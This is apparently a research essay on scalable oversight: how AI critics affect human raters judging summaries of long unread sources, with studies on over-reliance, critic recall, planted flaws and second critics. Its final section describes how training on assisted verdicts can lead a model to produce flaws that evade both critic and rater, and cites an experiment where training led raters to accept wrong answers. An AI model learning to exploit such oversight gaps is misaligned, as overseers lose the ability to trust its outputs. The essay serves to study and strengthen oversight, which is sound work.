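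They also need to know how raters would have done on the same cases without help. A b of 0.6 is an improvement if unaided raters would have scored 0.5, but a sign of over-reliance if they would have scored 0.8. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's research on helping raters, Bridgers (2024) described how an average can mislead, because raters may do better overall with an assistant but worse than they would have done alone on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

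With the values above, a rater who weighs the evidence is more accurate than one who always follows the critic only if the critic is right less than about 92% of the time. Above that, always following the critic would give more accurate verdicts, but the developer would learn nothing from them beyond the critic's own verdicts and would have no reason to pay the rater.

### The arguments on each side

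The case that critiques replace reading has four premises:

1. A critique turns a question about a whole book into a question about a few passages.
2. The rater can read those passages within the reading budget.
3. What the passages say does not depend on who pointed them out.
4. If the critique is false, the passages will usually show it, or an opponent will supply others that do.

On this view, a critic is like a book's index, which readers don't need to trust because they can turn to the page. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues fits this view. Raters with critiques found more planted flaws, while the share of valid critiques hardly fell. Even an unreliable critic may reduce how much a rater has to take on trust, because a rater without one has to trust nearly all of a novel's summary.

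The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which holds when a critic misreads the passage it quotes, because the rater can read the passage and disagree. The premise fails for Ruth's alibi in chapter 5, where the quoted passage supports the critic's mistake and only chapter 31 corrects it.

The case that critiques move trust starts from that failure:

1. The rater sees mainly the passages the critic selects.
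2. If the critic is wrong because it overlooked something, those passages will tend to support its mistake.
3. Checking them will therefore make the rater more confident in the wrong verdict.
4. The rater knows that the critic has read the book and is usually right, which is a good reason to side with it when in doubt.
5. So verdicts follow the critic in the very cases where an independent judgment would have been useful.

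This argument applies to careful raters too, and adding more raters would not help much. If five people see the same critique and the same passage, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a majority vote will keep it.

The argument is strongest for flaws the critic never mentions, and less convincing if critics mostly err by misreading passages, since raters can catch that. Suppose half of a critic's mistakes are false critiques and half are missed flaws. A rater who catches 90% of the false critiques but only 30% of the missed flaws would have a b of 0.6, an average that does not show how heavily the rater depends on the critic to raise the right issues.

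A middle view is that some trust is acceptable as long as someone measures it. Judges rely on clerks who have read the case files, and editors rely on fact-checkers. With a critic that is right 90% of the time and the more careful of the two invented raters, about 4 summaries in 100 would get a wrong verdict because the rater accepted the critic's mistake, and another 4 or 5 because the rater rejected a correct critique. A developer could decide whether those rates are tolerable and compare them with the error rate of raters who have no help.

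This seems the most reasonable position, but it has a weakness. The measured rates describe the summaries that the model writes today. If the developer uses the verdicts for training, the model will learn to make more of the errors that get past both critic and rater, and b will fall even if the critic stays the same, so the developer would have to keep measuring. Estimating q is also hard when nobody has time to read the sources.

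### Five minutes with a story and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues asked people four-option questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to look at. For 100 questions, participants could chat with an AI assistant that had the whole story in its input, and for another 100 they had only the story. Five people took part, but the researchers left out one who scored 89% without help, because the experiment required people who needed the assistant.

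The other four averaged 49% on their own and 77% with the assistant. The assistant alone scored 59%, or 67% when it reasoned step by step and a program chose the best of 20 attempts. When the researchers combined the four people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 86%. The best published figure for people without a time limit was about 94%.

The formula shows that these people did more than follow the assistant. Copying its direct answers would have given them a score of about 59%. To reach 77%, they must have been right on at least 43% of the questions it got wrong, even if they never rejected a correct answer. Measured against the assistant's better score of 67%, the minimum is 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These minimums are approximate because the researchers tested the assistant alone on a larger set of questions. The assistant may also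 have corrected itself during some conversations, in which case people could have got those questions right by following it.

Participants' descriptions of their methods suggest that they checked the assistant's answers against the story. They asked the assistant for a quote that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. When it paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive phrase it had used, such as "radium gun". They found the assistant less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details or make too much of weak hints.

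There were also signs of misplaced trust. The group gave its highest confidence rating to 89 of its combined answers, and about 11 of those were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false statements that sounded confident and plausible. They did not report accuracy separately for the questions the assistant got wrong, so we can't tell whether people did worse on those than they would have alone.

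Unlike real raters, participants learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out how far to trust the assistant. Their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the work, which suggests that this advantage didn't matter much.

The same study also tested people on difficult exam questions from many subjects, with no text to consult. Accuracy was 57% for people alone, at most 66% for the assistant alone and 75% for people with the assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with wrong answers. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. This could mean that they answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them. That strategy can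 be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument.

Hard questions may also take longer, so the pattern is weak evidence of deference. It did not appear in the story task, where right and wrong answers both averaged 4.5 messages. The story task is therefore better evidence that people can check an assistant, and it is also the most similar to judging a summary.

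### Fact-checkers who saw a wrong verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides the most informative measurements of a and b. Raters judged whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. For each of 1,918 sentences, the majority view of three trained fact-checkers counted as the correct answer.

An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The main test used those 280 sentences. Ten groups of about 72 people rated them and some other sentences. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web.

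The table shows three of the groups. The figure of about 45% follows from the other published numbers. The last column shows the formula's result for an imaginary assistant that is right 90% of the time, with a and b unchanged.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall | Overall if it were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 70% |
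| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 78% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 82% |

Raters who saw all of the assistant's output scored slightly better overall than those who worked alone, though the difference could be due to chance, and they did much worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Showing raters the search results and quotes without the reasoning and verdicts was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

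The table can also be read in terms of how often raters reached the assistant's verdict. Unaided raters, who never saw that verdict, reached it in roughly 71% of cases where it was right and 38% where it was wrong. With the full output, these rates rose to 86% and 55%. Agreement rose about as much for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so raters became more willing to agree but no better at telling when they should. With only search results and quotes, agreement rose by 8 points for right verdicts and fell slightly for wrong ones. By the definitions used here, the full output moved trust to the assistant, while the quotes partly replaced reading.

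The last column shows why this is easy to overlook. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the full output would appear to help most, though each mistake would mislead raters just as badly. The calculation is only an illustration, because sentences that an assistant usually gets right are probably easier for people too.

In the remaining groups, showing the assistant's verdict alone helped when it was right and caused no statistically significant harm when it was wrong. Adding either a confidence score or the quotes and reasoning made the harm statistically significant. Neither search results alone nor a one-round debate between two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts made a measurable difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong. The debate was twice as long as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored it.

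Offering some raters double their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the full output. In a later round, the raters had more practice and scored 74.1% unaided on the 280 sentences. The quotes no longer helped them, but wrong verdicts still did harm, and the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of help, and longest with search results alone. This may be because unaided raters could stop searching whenever they liked, while those with help had more to read. If the help improved verdicts by giving raters more to read, it didn't replace much reading.

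Jain and colleagues point out a limitation in how they measured over-reliance. They sorted sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, but an assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from the right quotes. That may be why its quotes were harmless even when its verdicts were wrong. If it had missed the decisive web page, the quotes might have misled raters too.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

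In two experiments, Recchia and colleagues found that neither of two simple forms of help did better overall than open consultancy, where a model defends its own answer.

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each, covering medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. For each question, they gave their own estimate and then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chatbot, spending about seven minutes per question. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right for three of each person's four.

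People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by agreeing with the chatbot every time. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong, so b was about 0.38. That overstates how often they overcame its mistakes by their own effort. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation, and 12 others involved slips, outside knowledge or no useful information. In the other 40, about a fifth of the 192, people caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

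Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less toward the chatbot's answer than the others and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and the planned tests found no overall benefit.

The second experiment gave participants much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first gave an estimate and then read an answer and argument from GPT-4. They knew the answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% of them were. Half of the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

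People with the guiding questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Ten more people who did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4 also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 of the others, and two scored below 60%. The scores of people who had seen GPT-4's answers were mostly within a few points of 75%, as one would expect if many of them had followed those answers.

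After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They think people who found support for any of GPT-4's claims took it as support for the conclusion. The same thing happened among participants who could earn $15 for every correct answer.

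This is the best available evidence for the third premise of the moved-trust argument, that checking can strengthen a wrong belief. It is not conclusive, because web pages may mislead people on the same questions GPT-4 got wrong, whatever those people believed at the start. The guiding questions were also a poor test of critiques, because they listed things to look up but did not identify what was wrong, and experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

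Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern leading model in which any form of oversight had beaten open consultancy. Most of the favorable results for debate came from comparisons with a less reliable consultant.

### Which tasks resemble an unread source

These experiments differ in what people could check, and that affects how much they reveal about summaries.

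| Task | What people could check | Resemblance to judging a summary of an unread source |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Bowman and colleagues | The story, for five minutes | Closest, though the story is short and each question says what to look for |
| Exam questions, Bowman and colleagues | The assistant's answers against their own knowledge | Weak, because people have no source to consult |
| Fact-checking, Jain and colleagues | The web | Fairly close to a research report, but no sentence can leave anything out |
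| Specialist questions with a chatbot, Recchia and colleagues | Whether the chatbot contradicted itself | Weak, because people have no source and lack expertise |
| Specialist questions with research, Recchia and colleagues | The web, for about 20 minutes | Partial, because people lack expertise as well as time |

The two closest matches are also the more encouraging. In both, people could compare an AI system's claim with a text that showed whether it was true, and they mostly knew how to use that text once they found it. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a character admits to taking a train, but far fewer people can tell whether a court would allow a piece of evidence, even with the relevant rule in front of them.

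But none of the tasks required people to notice an omission, and an unread novel is harder to check than any of the texts here. In five minutes, someone can search a 5,000-word story for a few key words and read around each one, but the same searches in a novel would return too many passages to read in that time. The favorable results therefore probably apply most to critiques about a specific event or name, and least to those about themes and emphasis.

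### Designs that might reduce deference

One option is to give raters evidence without a verdict. The fact-checking study directly supports this, at least for inexperienced raters. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar separation in academic publishing in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They propose that reviewers should not be able to turn their own critiques into recommendations to accept or reject a paper without an independent check of the evidence. Their argument is about institutions, but the same rule could apply to a critic and a rater.

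Presenting evidence without a verdict is harder with critiques than with fact-checks, because a critique is already a verdict on part of the summary. "Ruth was not in London" gives the rater a conclusion. A neutral version would repeat the summary's claim about Ruth and list the relevant passages from chapters 5 and 31. That removes the pressure to agree, but the critic still chooses the passages. If it overlooked chapter 31, the rater would see only the alibi in chapter 5. The neutral version is also harder to interpret, and a rater who doesn't know the book may misunderstand a passage that the critic could have explained.

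A developer can also show two possible answers instead of one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The 122 questions came from eight collections, and the model was unsure about all of them. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

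So people did not over-rely on the model, but they didn't become reliably better at catching its mistakes. The results for two-sided arguments are fairly similar. These arguments made people less inclined to follow the chatbot in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, and neither helped nor hurt in the fact-checking study. Showing both sides seems to reduce deference, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain in overall accuracy.

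Raters could also record their own judgment before they see the critic's. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research by Bansal and colleagues in which people did worse if they saw an AI system's answer before attempting the problem. Their own participants noticed something similar with the exam questions, and one wrote that asking for facts first helped them avoid "getting primed into believing false answers". Jain and colleagues cite other experiments in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance.

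However, everyone in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate first, and many still followed the model. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so the results cannot show whether deference would otherwise have been worse. The step may also help little when raters have not read the source. A first judgment protects people only if they have some basis for it, and the summary alone gives raters no basis for judging its accuracy. It would make more sense to ask for a judgment after raters have read the cited passages but before they see the critic's interpretation. None of these studies tried that order.

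In the fact-checking study, showing raters the assistant's confidence, which could have helped them discount its weaker claims, did not stop them from over-relying on its verdicts. The scores were fairly accurate estimates of how often the assistant was right, and for the 280 hardest sentences they were all 62% or lower, which the screen labeled "low". Among raters who saw the full output, adding the score made little difference. When the assistant was right, their accuracy was 84% with the score and 86% without it, and when it was wrong, its output still did significant harm. Jain and colleagues mention research suggesting that doubts expressed in words may work better than numbers.

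Confidence was more useful for deciding which sentences people should judge. The researchers kept the assistant's verdict for the sentences it was surer about and let a majority of unaided raters decide the other 280. This gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters had search results and quotes, although some of these raters had practiced in earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, which may have inflated the results slightly.

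Xu and colleagues divided questions from eight kinds of task between people and GPT-5-mini in a similar way, which raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which questions people should take over. People were also right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which left little to gain.

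A developer could divide the work on summaries in the same way, sending raters only the ones the critic is unsure about. No human would check the critic's verdict on the others, so this openly moves trust to the critic for most summaries to save raters' time for the uncertain ones. It would work for ambiguous passages, where the critic has some reason for doubt, but it would not catch the alibi, because a critic that overlooked chapter 31 would have no reason to be unsure.

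## Checking the critic without reading the whole source

A critic that overlooked chapter 31 of the mystery might not flag a summary's claim that Ruth was in London. The rater would then have a readable summary, no critique and no passage to look up. How much the lack of a critique should reassure the rater depends on how often the critic misses serious flaws. A developer can estimate that rate without having anyone read every book.

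### What a critic's silence means

*Critic recall* is the share of seriously flawed summaries on which the critic raises a valid, serious critique. Suppose 30% of summaries are seriously flawed, the critic's recall is 80%, and it raises a serious but false objection to 10% of sound summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 300 are seriously flawed, and the critic misses 60 of them. It raises no serious objection to 630 of the 700 sound ones. So of the 690 summaries that get no serious objection, 60, or about 9%, are seriously flawed.

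This is an application of Bayes' rule. If f is the share of summaries with a serious flaw, r is critic recall and a is the share of sound summaries that draw a false objection, then

chance of a flaw after silence = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

The table keeps f at 30% and a at 10%.

| Critic recall | Chance of a serious flaw after silence | Chance of a serious flaw after an objection |
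|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 81% |
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 45% | 21% | 66% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |

If the critic's recall is 45%, its silence lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 30% to 21%. Recall that low is plausible, since Saunders and colleagues' raters found planted flaws about that often even with the help of model critiques. When recall equals the rate of false objections, as in the last row, the critic's output gives no information about whether the summary has a serious flaw.

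The result also depends on how good the summaries are to begin with. If only 5% were seriously flawed, a summary in which the critic with 45% recall found no flaw would have a 3% chance of being seriously flawed. That chance is low mostly because the summary was probably fine before the critic checked it.

The calculation leaves out the case where a critic misses the real flaw in a summary and objects to something else. A rater who looks up that objection and finds it false is in much the same position as if the critic had said nothing, and may even feel more confident in the summary because it passed a check.

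Recall also differs between kinds of flaw, so a single recall figure can't show how reliable a critic is for each kind. A critic may catch nearly every wrong name but miss most distorted themes. If it reports no flaws, the names are probably right, but the themes could still be distorted.

### Planted flaws

A developer can estimate the critic's recall by planting flaws in a summary, such as changing the murderer's name or deleting a key event, and recording whether the critic objects. This takes little work because the developer already knows where each flaw is. If the critic finds 80 of 100 planted flaws, its estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

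A large recent test of this kind used research papers instead of summaries. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a clearly labeled AI review of each of 22,977 papers. To test the system, they had another OpenAI model insert 783 errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. A model then judged whether each review had identified the inserted error.

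The reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% when the model wrote a review from a single prompt. At the 64% rate, and with the other numbers assumed above, a review that reported no serious flaw would still leave about a 15% chance that there was one. The system found 76% of errors in the papers' technical content but only 45% of those concerning their significance. A stage that looked specifically at significance had found 53% of those errors, so the final review omitted some that the system had detected. Saunders and colleagues saw a similar gap between what a model could detect and what its critiques stated.

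Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. For example, an edited name contradicts a sentence in the book, while Ruth's alibi might mislead both the summarizing model and the critic. Planted flaws can also be harder to find if people hide them carefully. Either way, they measure only recall, so to estimate how often the critic raises false objections, the developer also needs summaries that someone has confirmed to be sound.

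A test can also contain clues to its answers. *SciTrue* (2026), which describes a system for checking scientific claims, reports an implausible initial score of 99.4%, traced partly to a hidden label that showed which claims belonged together. In a test of a critic, even a change of style in the edited sentence could be such a clue.

### Reading a few sources in full

People have to read some of the sources to find out which mistakes the summarizing model actually makes. Wu and colleagues found that a novel takes 12 hours, so 20 novels would take 240 hours. If 30% of the summaries were seriously flawed, readers would find only six flawed summaries. A critic that caught five of those six could have a true recall anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

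Readers can judge several summaries after one reading, as they did for *FABLES*. Five summaries of each novel would give about 30 flawed ones. These 30 would tell the developer less than flawed summaries of 30 different novels, because one confusing chapter might cause the same error in all five summaries of a novel.

A developer who mainly wants to know how often summaries are seriously flawed when the critic raises no objection can have readers spend their time on the sources of those summaries. If the readers find no serious flaw in 30 of them, each of a different book, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious flaws is below 10%. This measures the chance in the middle column of the table directly, without separate estimates of recall and false objections.

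Of these methods, full readings come closest to a correct answer, but readers forget details and disagree about what is serious. The sample also may not match the developer's real workload. A critic that does well on recent novels, for which it is easy to find readers, may do badly on court records.

### Checking random claims

A rater can also pick claims from a summary at random and look each one up. If a share p of the claims are wrong and the rater makes n checks, the chance of finding at least one error is

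1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are wrong, a rater who checks 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 checks. At 2.5 minutes per passage, 20 checks take 50 minutes and 59 take about two and a half hours.

The formula assumes a large pool of claims, such as those in all the summaries a model wrote in a week. A single book summary may contain only 24 claims. If one of those is wrong, checking 20 of them at random has an 83% chance of finding it. To test the critic instead of the summaries, the developer would draw only from claims the critic did not dispute, so that every error found is one the critic missed.

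Some claims, such as "Crane never leaves the garden," take more than one passage to check. If half of the wrong claims are of this kind, only 2.5% of all claims contain an error that the rater can find by reading one passage. Twenty checks would then find an error only 40% of the time, and the rater would need 119 checks to reach 95%. Raters should record difficult claims as unchecked, because replacing them with easier ones would make the summary look more accurate than it is. Random checks also cannot find omissions.

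Software can greatly reduce the work of random checks if the question is simple enough. Biswas and colleagues sampled 100 of their system's reviews, which contained 1,356 citations, and used a commercial tool to check whether the cited works existed. The tool flagged ten, and when the researchers looked those up by hand, they found one real mistake, a paper with the wrong publication venue. This is a very good result, but the check did not cover whether the works supported what the reviews said about them.

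### What a second critic adds

A developer can also run a second critic, which needs little more than computing time. Suppose both critics have a recall of 80% and 30% of summaries are seriously flawed. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4% of the flawed summaries, and a summary that neither objected to would have about a 2% chance of being seriously flawed. But if the second critic caught only a quarter of the flawed summaries that the first one missed, both would miss 15%, and the chance would be about 7%, not much better than the 9% for one critic. If their false objections were unrelated, 19% of sound summaries would receive at least one, compared with 10% for one critic, so the rater would have more to check.

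Models often make related mistakes because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. *SciTrue* combines several models and counts a pair of claims as correct only if the group labels both correctly. Adding Claude Fable 5 to a group that already included GPT-5.5 raised the group's score on 352 pairs from 95.6% to 96.2%, a gain of about two pairs. *SciTrue* suggests that stronger models make more similar mistakes, so each addition helps less. There was also little left to gain, since the group had only about 15 pairs wrong before the addition.

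The AAAI-26 pilot used a second critic, a smaller OpenAI model called o4-mini, to check each finished review. It had no access to the paper or the original instructions, and no indication that an AI system had written the review. It checked whether the review revealed the authors' identities, used offensive language, seemed biased or lacked a required part. It also noted possible ethical problems and rule violations in the papers, and rated each review's quality. People then inspected the reviews with possible problems and found several papers that revealed their authors, for example in the acknowledgments, and a few with possible ethical problems, such as license violations.

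A second critic that doesn't have the source can catch only problems that show in the text it receives. Given a book summary and the first critic's critiques, it could notice that a critique cites no chapter, contradicts another critique or objects to something the summary does not claim. It could not tell that Ruth's alibi is false or that the first critic overlooked the clerk's drowning. A high rating from such a critic means a critique is clear and complete in form, which a rater could also judge without the book.

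In the pilot, GPT-5 also reread every draft review against the paper and looked for unsupported claims. It had the evidence it needed, but the same model could repeat its own misreading. Human reviewers may catch other problems. In a survey, 49% of the reviewers and committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. Almost as many, 47%, agreed that it had found problems a human would have had trouble catching. The survey was voluntary, so these shares may not represent all reviewers, but they suggest that people and models miss different things.

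### How well models judge summaries of long documents

A second critic with the source is useful only if it can judge a long summary. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people on several kinds of documents. The longest were 17 government reports, summarized by 12 systems. Three experts had already rated the summaries.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

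| Judge | Coverage of news articles | Accuracy on government reports | Coverage of government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Linkbricks-V6-32B | 0.85 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Average of the three | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Majority vote | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The judges agreed well with people on coverage for news articles but not at all for government reports. Combining the judges did not help, which would be expected if they all failed for the same reason. ROUGE-2, a simple measure from 2004 that counts matching pairs of neighboring words, reached 0.55 on the same coverage ratings.

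These results leave open whether current models can judge coverage. The judges were small by the standards of 2026, and with so few reports and systems, none of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero. The human ratings are also an imperfect measure of coverage. The experts marked whether each sentence in a summary was relevant, and the rating was the average of those marks, so a summary could score well and still leave out half the report.

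The same team got better agreement by asking specific questions. In *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model judges coverage in three steps:

1. It reads the source and writes 6 to 12 questions about the most important information.
2. It tries to answer each question from the summary alone.
3. The share of questions it can answer becomes the coverage score.

On the government reports, this score had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' coverage ratings when the largest of the three models produced it, and 0.24 when Llama-3.1-8B did. The largest model's correlation was far higher than that of the direct ratings, but about the same as ROUGE-2's. To measure accuracy, the method reverses the steps, taking questions from the summary and answering them from the source. On the same reports, the largest model's accuracy scores had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.27 with the experts'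 ratings, none statistically significant.

People who examined the questions judged that 92% asked for key information, but only 60% of the sets covered everything a summary should address. A summary could answer every question and still omit something important. The method also sometimes missed an answer that was in the summary. But a list of unanswered questions could be more useful to a rater than a score. For example, a rater who saw "How does the judge's clerk die?" on the list would learn that the summary leaves out a death.

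### Testing models on claims about whole novels

Checking whether a single claim about a novel is true is easier than judging whether a summary covers the right things. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes NoCha, a test built on such claims. Readers of 67 recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. In a pair about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character named Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

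The model receives the whole book and one claim, and labels the claim true or false. Claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both correctly. A model that called every claim true would be right about half of them but get no credit, and random guessing would score 25%. *CLIPPER* (2025), which applies the same rule to claims about 479 older books, notes that the rule also makes a model less likely to succeed for the wrong reason.

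GPT-4o, the best model in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, judged both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs, while human readers found the task easy. If its mistakes on the two claims in a pair were unrelated, it judged about 75% of single claims correctly. No open-weight model did better than chance. Models did much better when one sentence from the book was enough to check the claims, but the largest share of pairs required reasoning over the entire book.

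GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones very likely score higher. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a related task of 176 questions about long fiction, each requiring several pieces of evidence. When the model received only the chapters with the evidence, it answered all 176 correctly. When it received every chapter up to that point in the story, a median of about 80,000 tokens, it answered 85% correctly. Opus 4.8 could evidently understand the evidence but did not always find or use it in the longer text.

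This is encouraging for critiques that cite chapters, because a second model could check them against those chapters very reliably. It gives less reason to trust a summary when the critic reports no errors. The people who made the test knew which chapters contained the evidence, but a critic has to find them itself. When a program selected the passages, the score rose only to 90%, and that increase could be due to chance. The questions also told the model what to look for, and a critic reading a summary of a novel has no such guidance.

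### What training on assisted verdicts rewards

The discussion so far assumes that the summarizing model stays the same while the developer measures the critic. Training that model on raters' verdicts changes the mix of flaws in its summaries, because the training doesn't penalize flaws that both the critic and the rater miss.

In a hypothetical example, a critic catches 90% of factual slips, such as wrong names, but only 20% of distorted motives and themes. It also raises false objections to 10% of sound summaries. No summary has more than one serious flaw. Training reduces slips from 20% of summaries to 2%. Distortions start at 10% of summaries and either stay at that rate or double. They might double because a simple motive makes a smoother story.

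| | Before training | After, if distortions stay at 10% | After, if distortions double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a serious flaw | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Summaries that draw an objection | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Critic recall | 67% | 32% | 26% |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | 14% | 9% | 19% |

In both outcomes, objections fall by about half and the developer sees what looks like the same success, but the critic's silence becomes more reliable in one and less reliable in the other. The critic itself has not changed. Its recall falls because the flaws it was good at finding have mostly disappeared. A developer who still relied on the recall measured before training would greatly overestimate the share of remaining flaws that the critic catches.

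Some related evidence comes from systems that revise a summary in response to a model's feedback, without any training. *LongSumEval* revises for coverage first, and for accuracy only when the coverage score is high enough. On scientific papers, revision raised the average coverage score from 0.53 to 0.59, while the accuracy score fell from 0.78 to 0.73. On patents, both scores rose. The same models wrote the feedback and calculated the scores, so these changes may not match what a careful reader would find.

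In *LLM-ReSum*, people also compared summaries before and after revision. They preferred the revised version 97% of the time for coverage, 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. Feedback from an imperfect judge can therefore improve summaries, at least for documents short enough for people to check. But a developer who measured only coverage would have missed that clarity did not improve.

The main evidence on training with human verdicts is still Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, in which training the model led hurried raters to accept more wrong answers. Those raters worked without a critic. Chandna and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment with no human raters. No published study seems to have trained a summarizing model on critic-assisted verdicts and then had people who had read the sources check the results.

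A developer could reduce the risk by also training on verdicts from full readings. If readers checked 2% of summaries against the full source and caught every flaw in them, the chance of penalizing a distortion in the example would rise only from 20% to about 22%. Giving each of these verdicts 50 times the weight would make up for their small number, but a few mistaken readers could then have a large effect. The developer would also need to keep some full readings out of training and repeat them after each round. Otherwise it would have no independent way to tell whether the model's flaws had become rarer or only harder to find.
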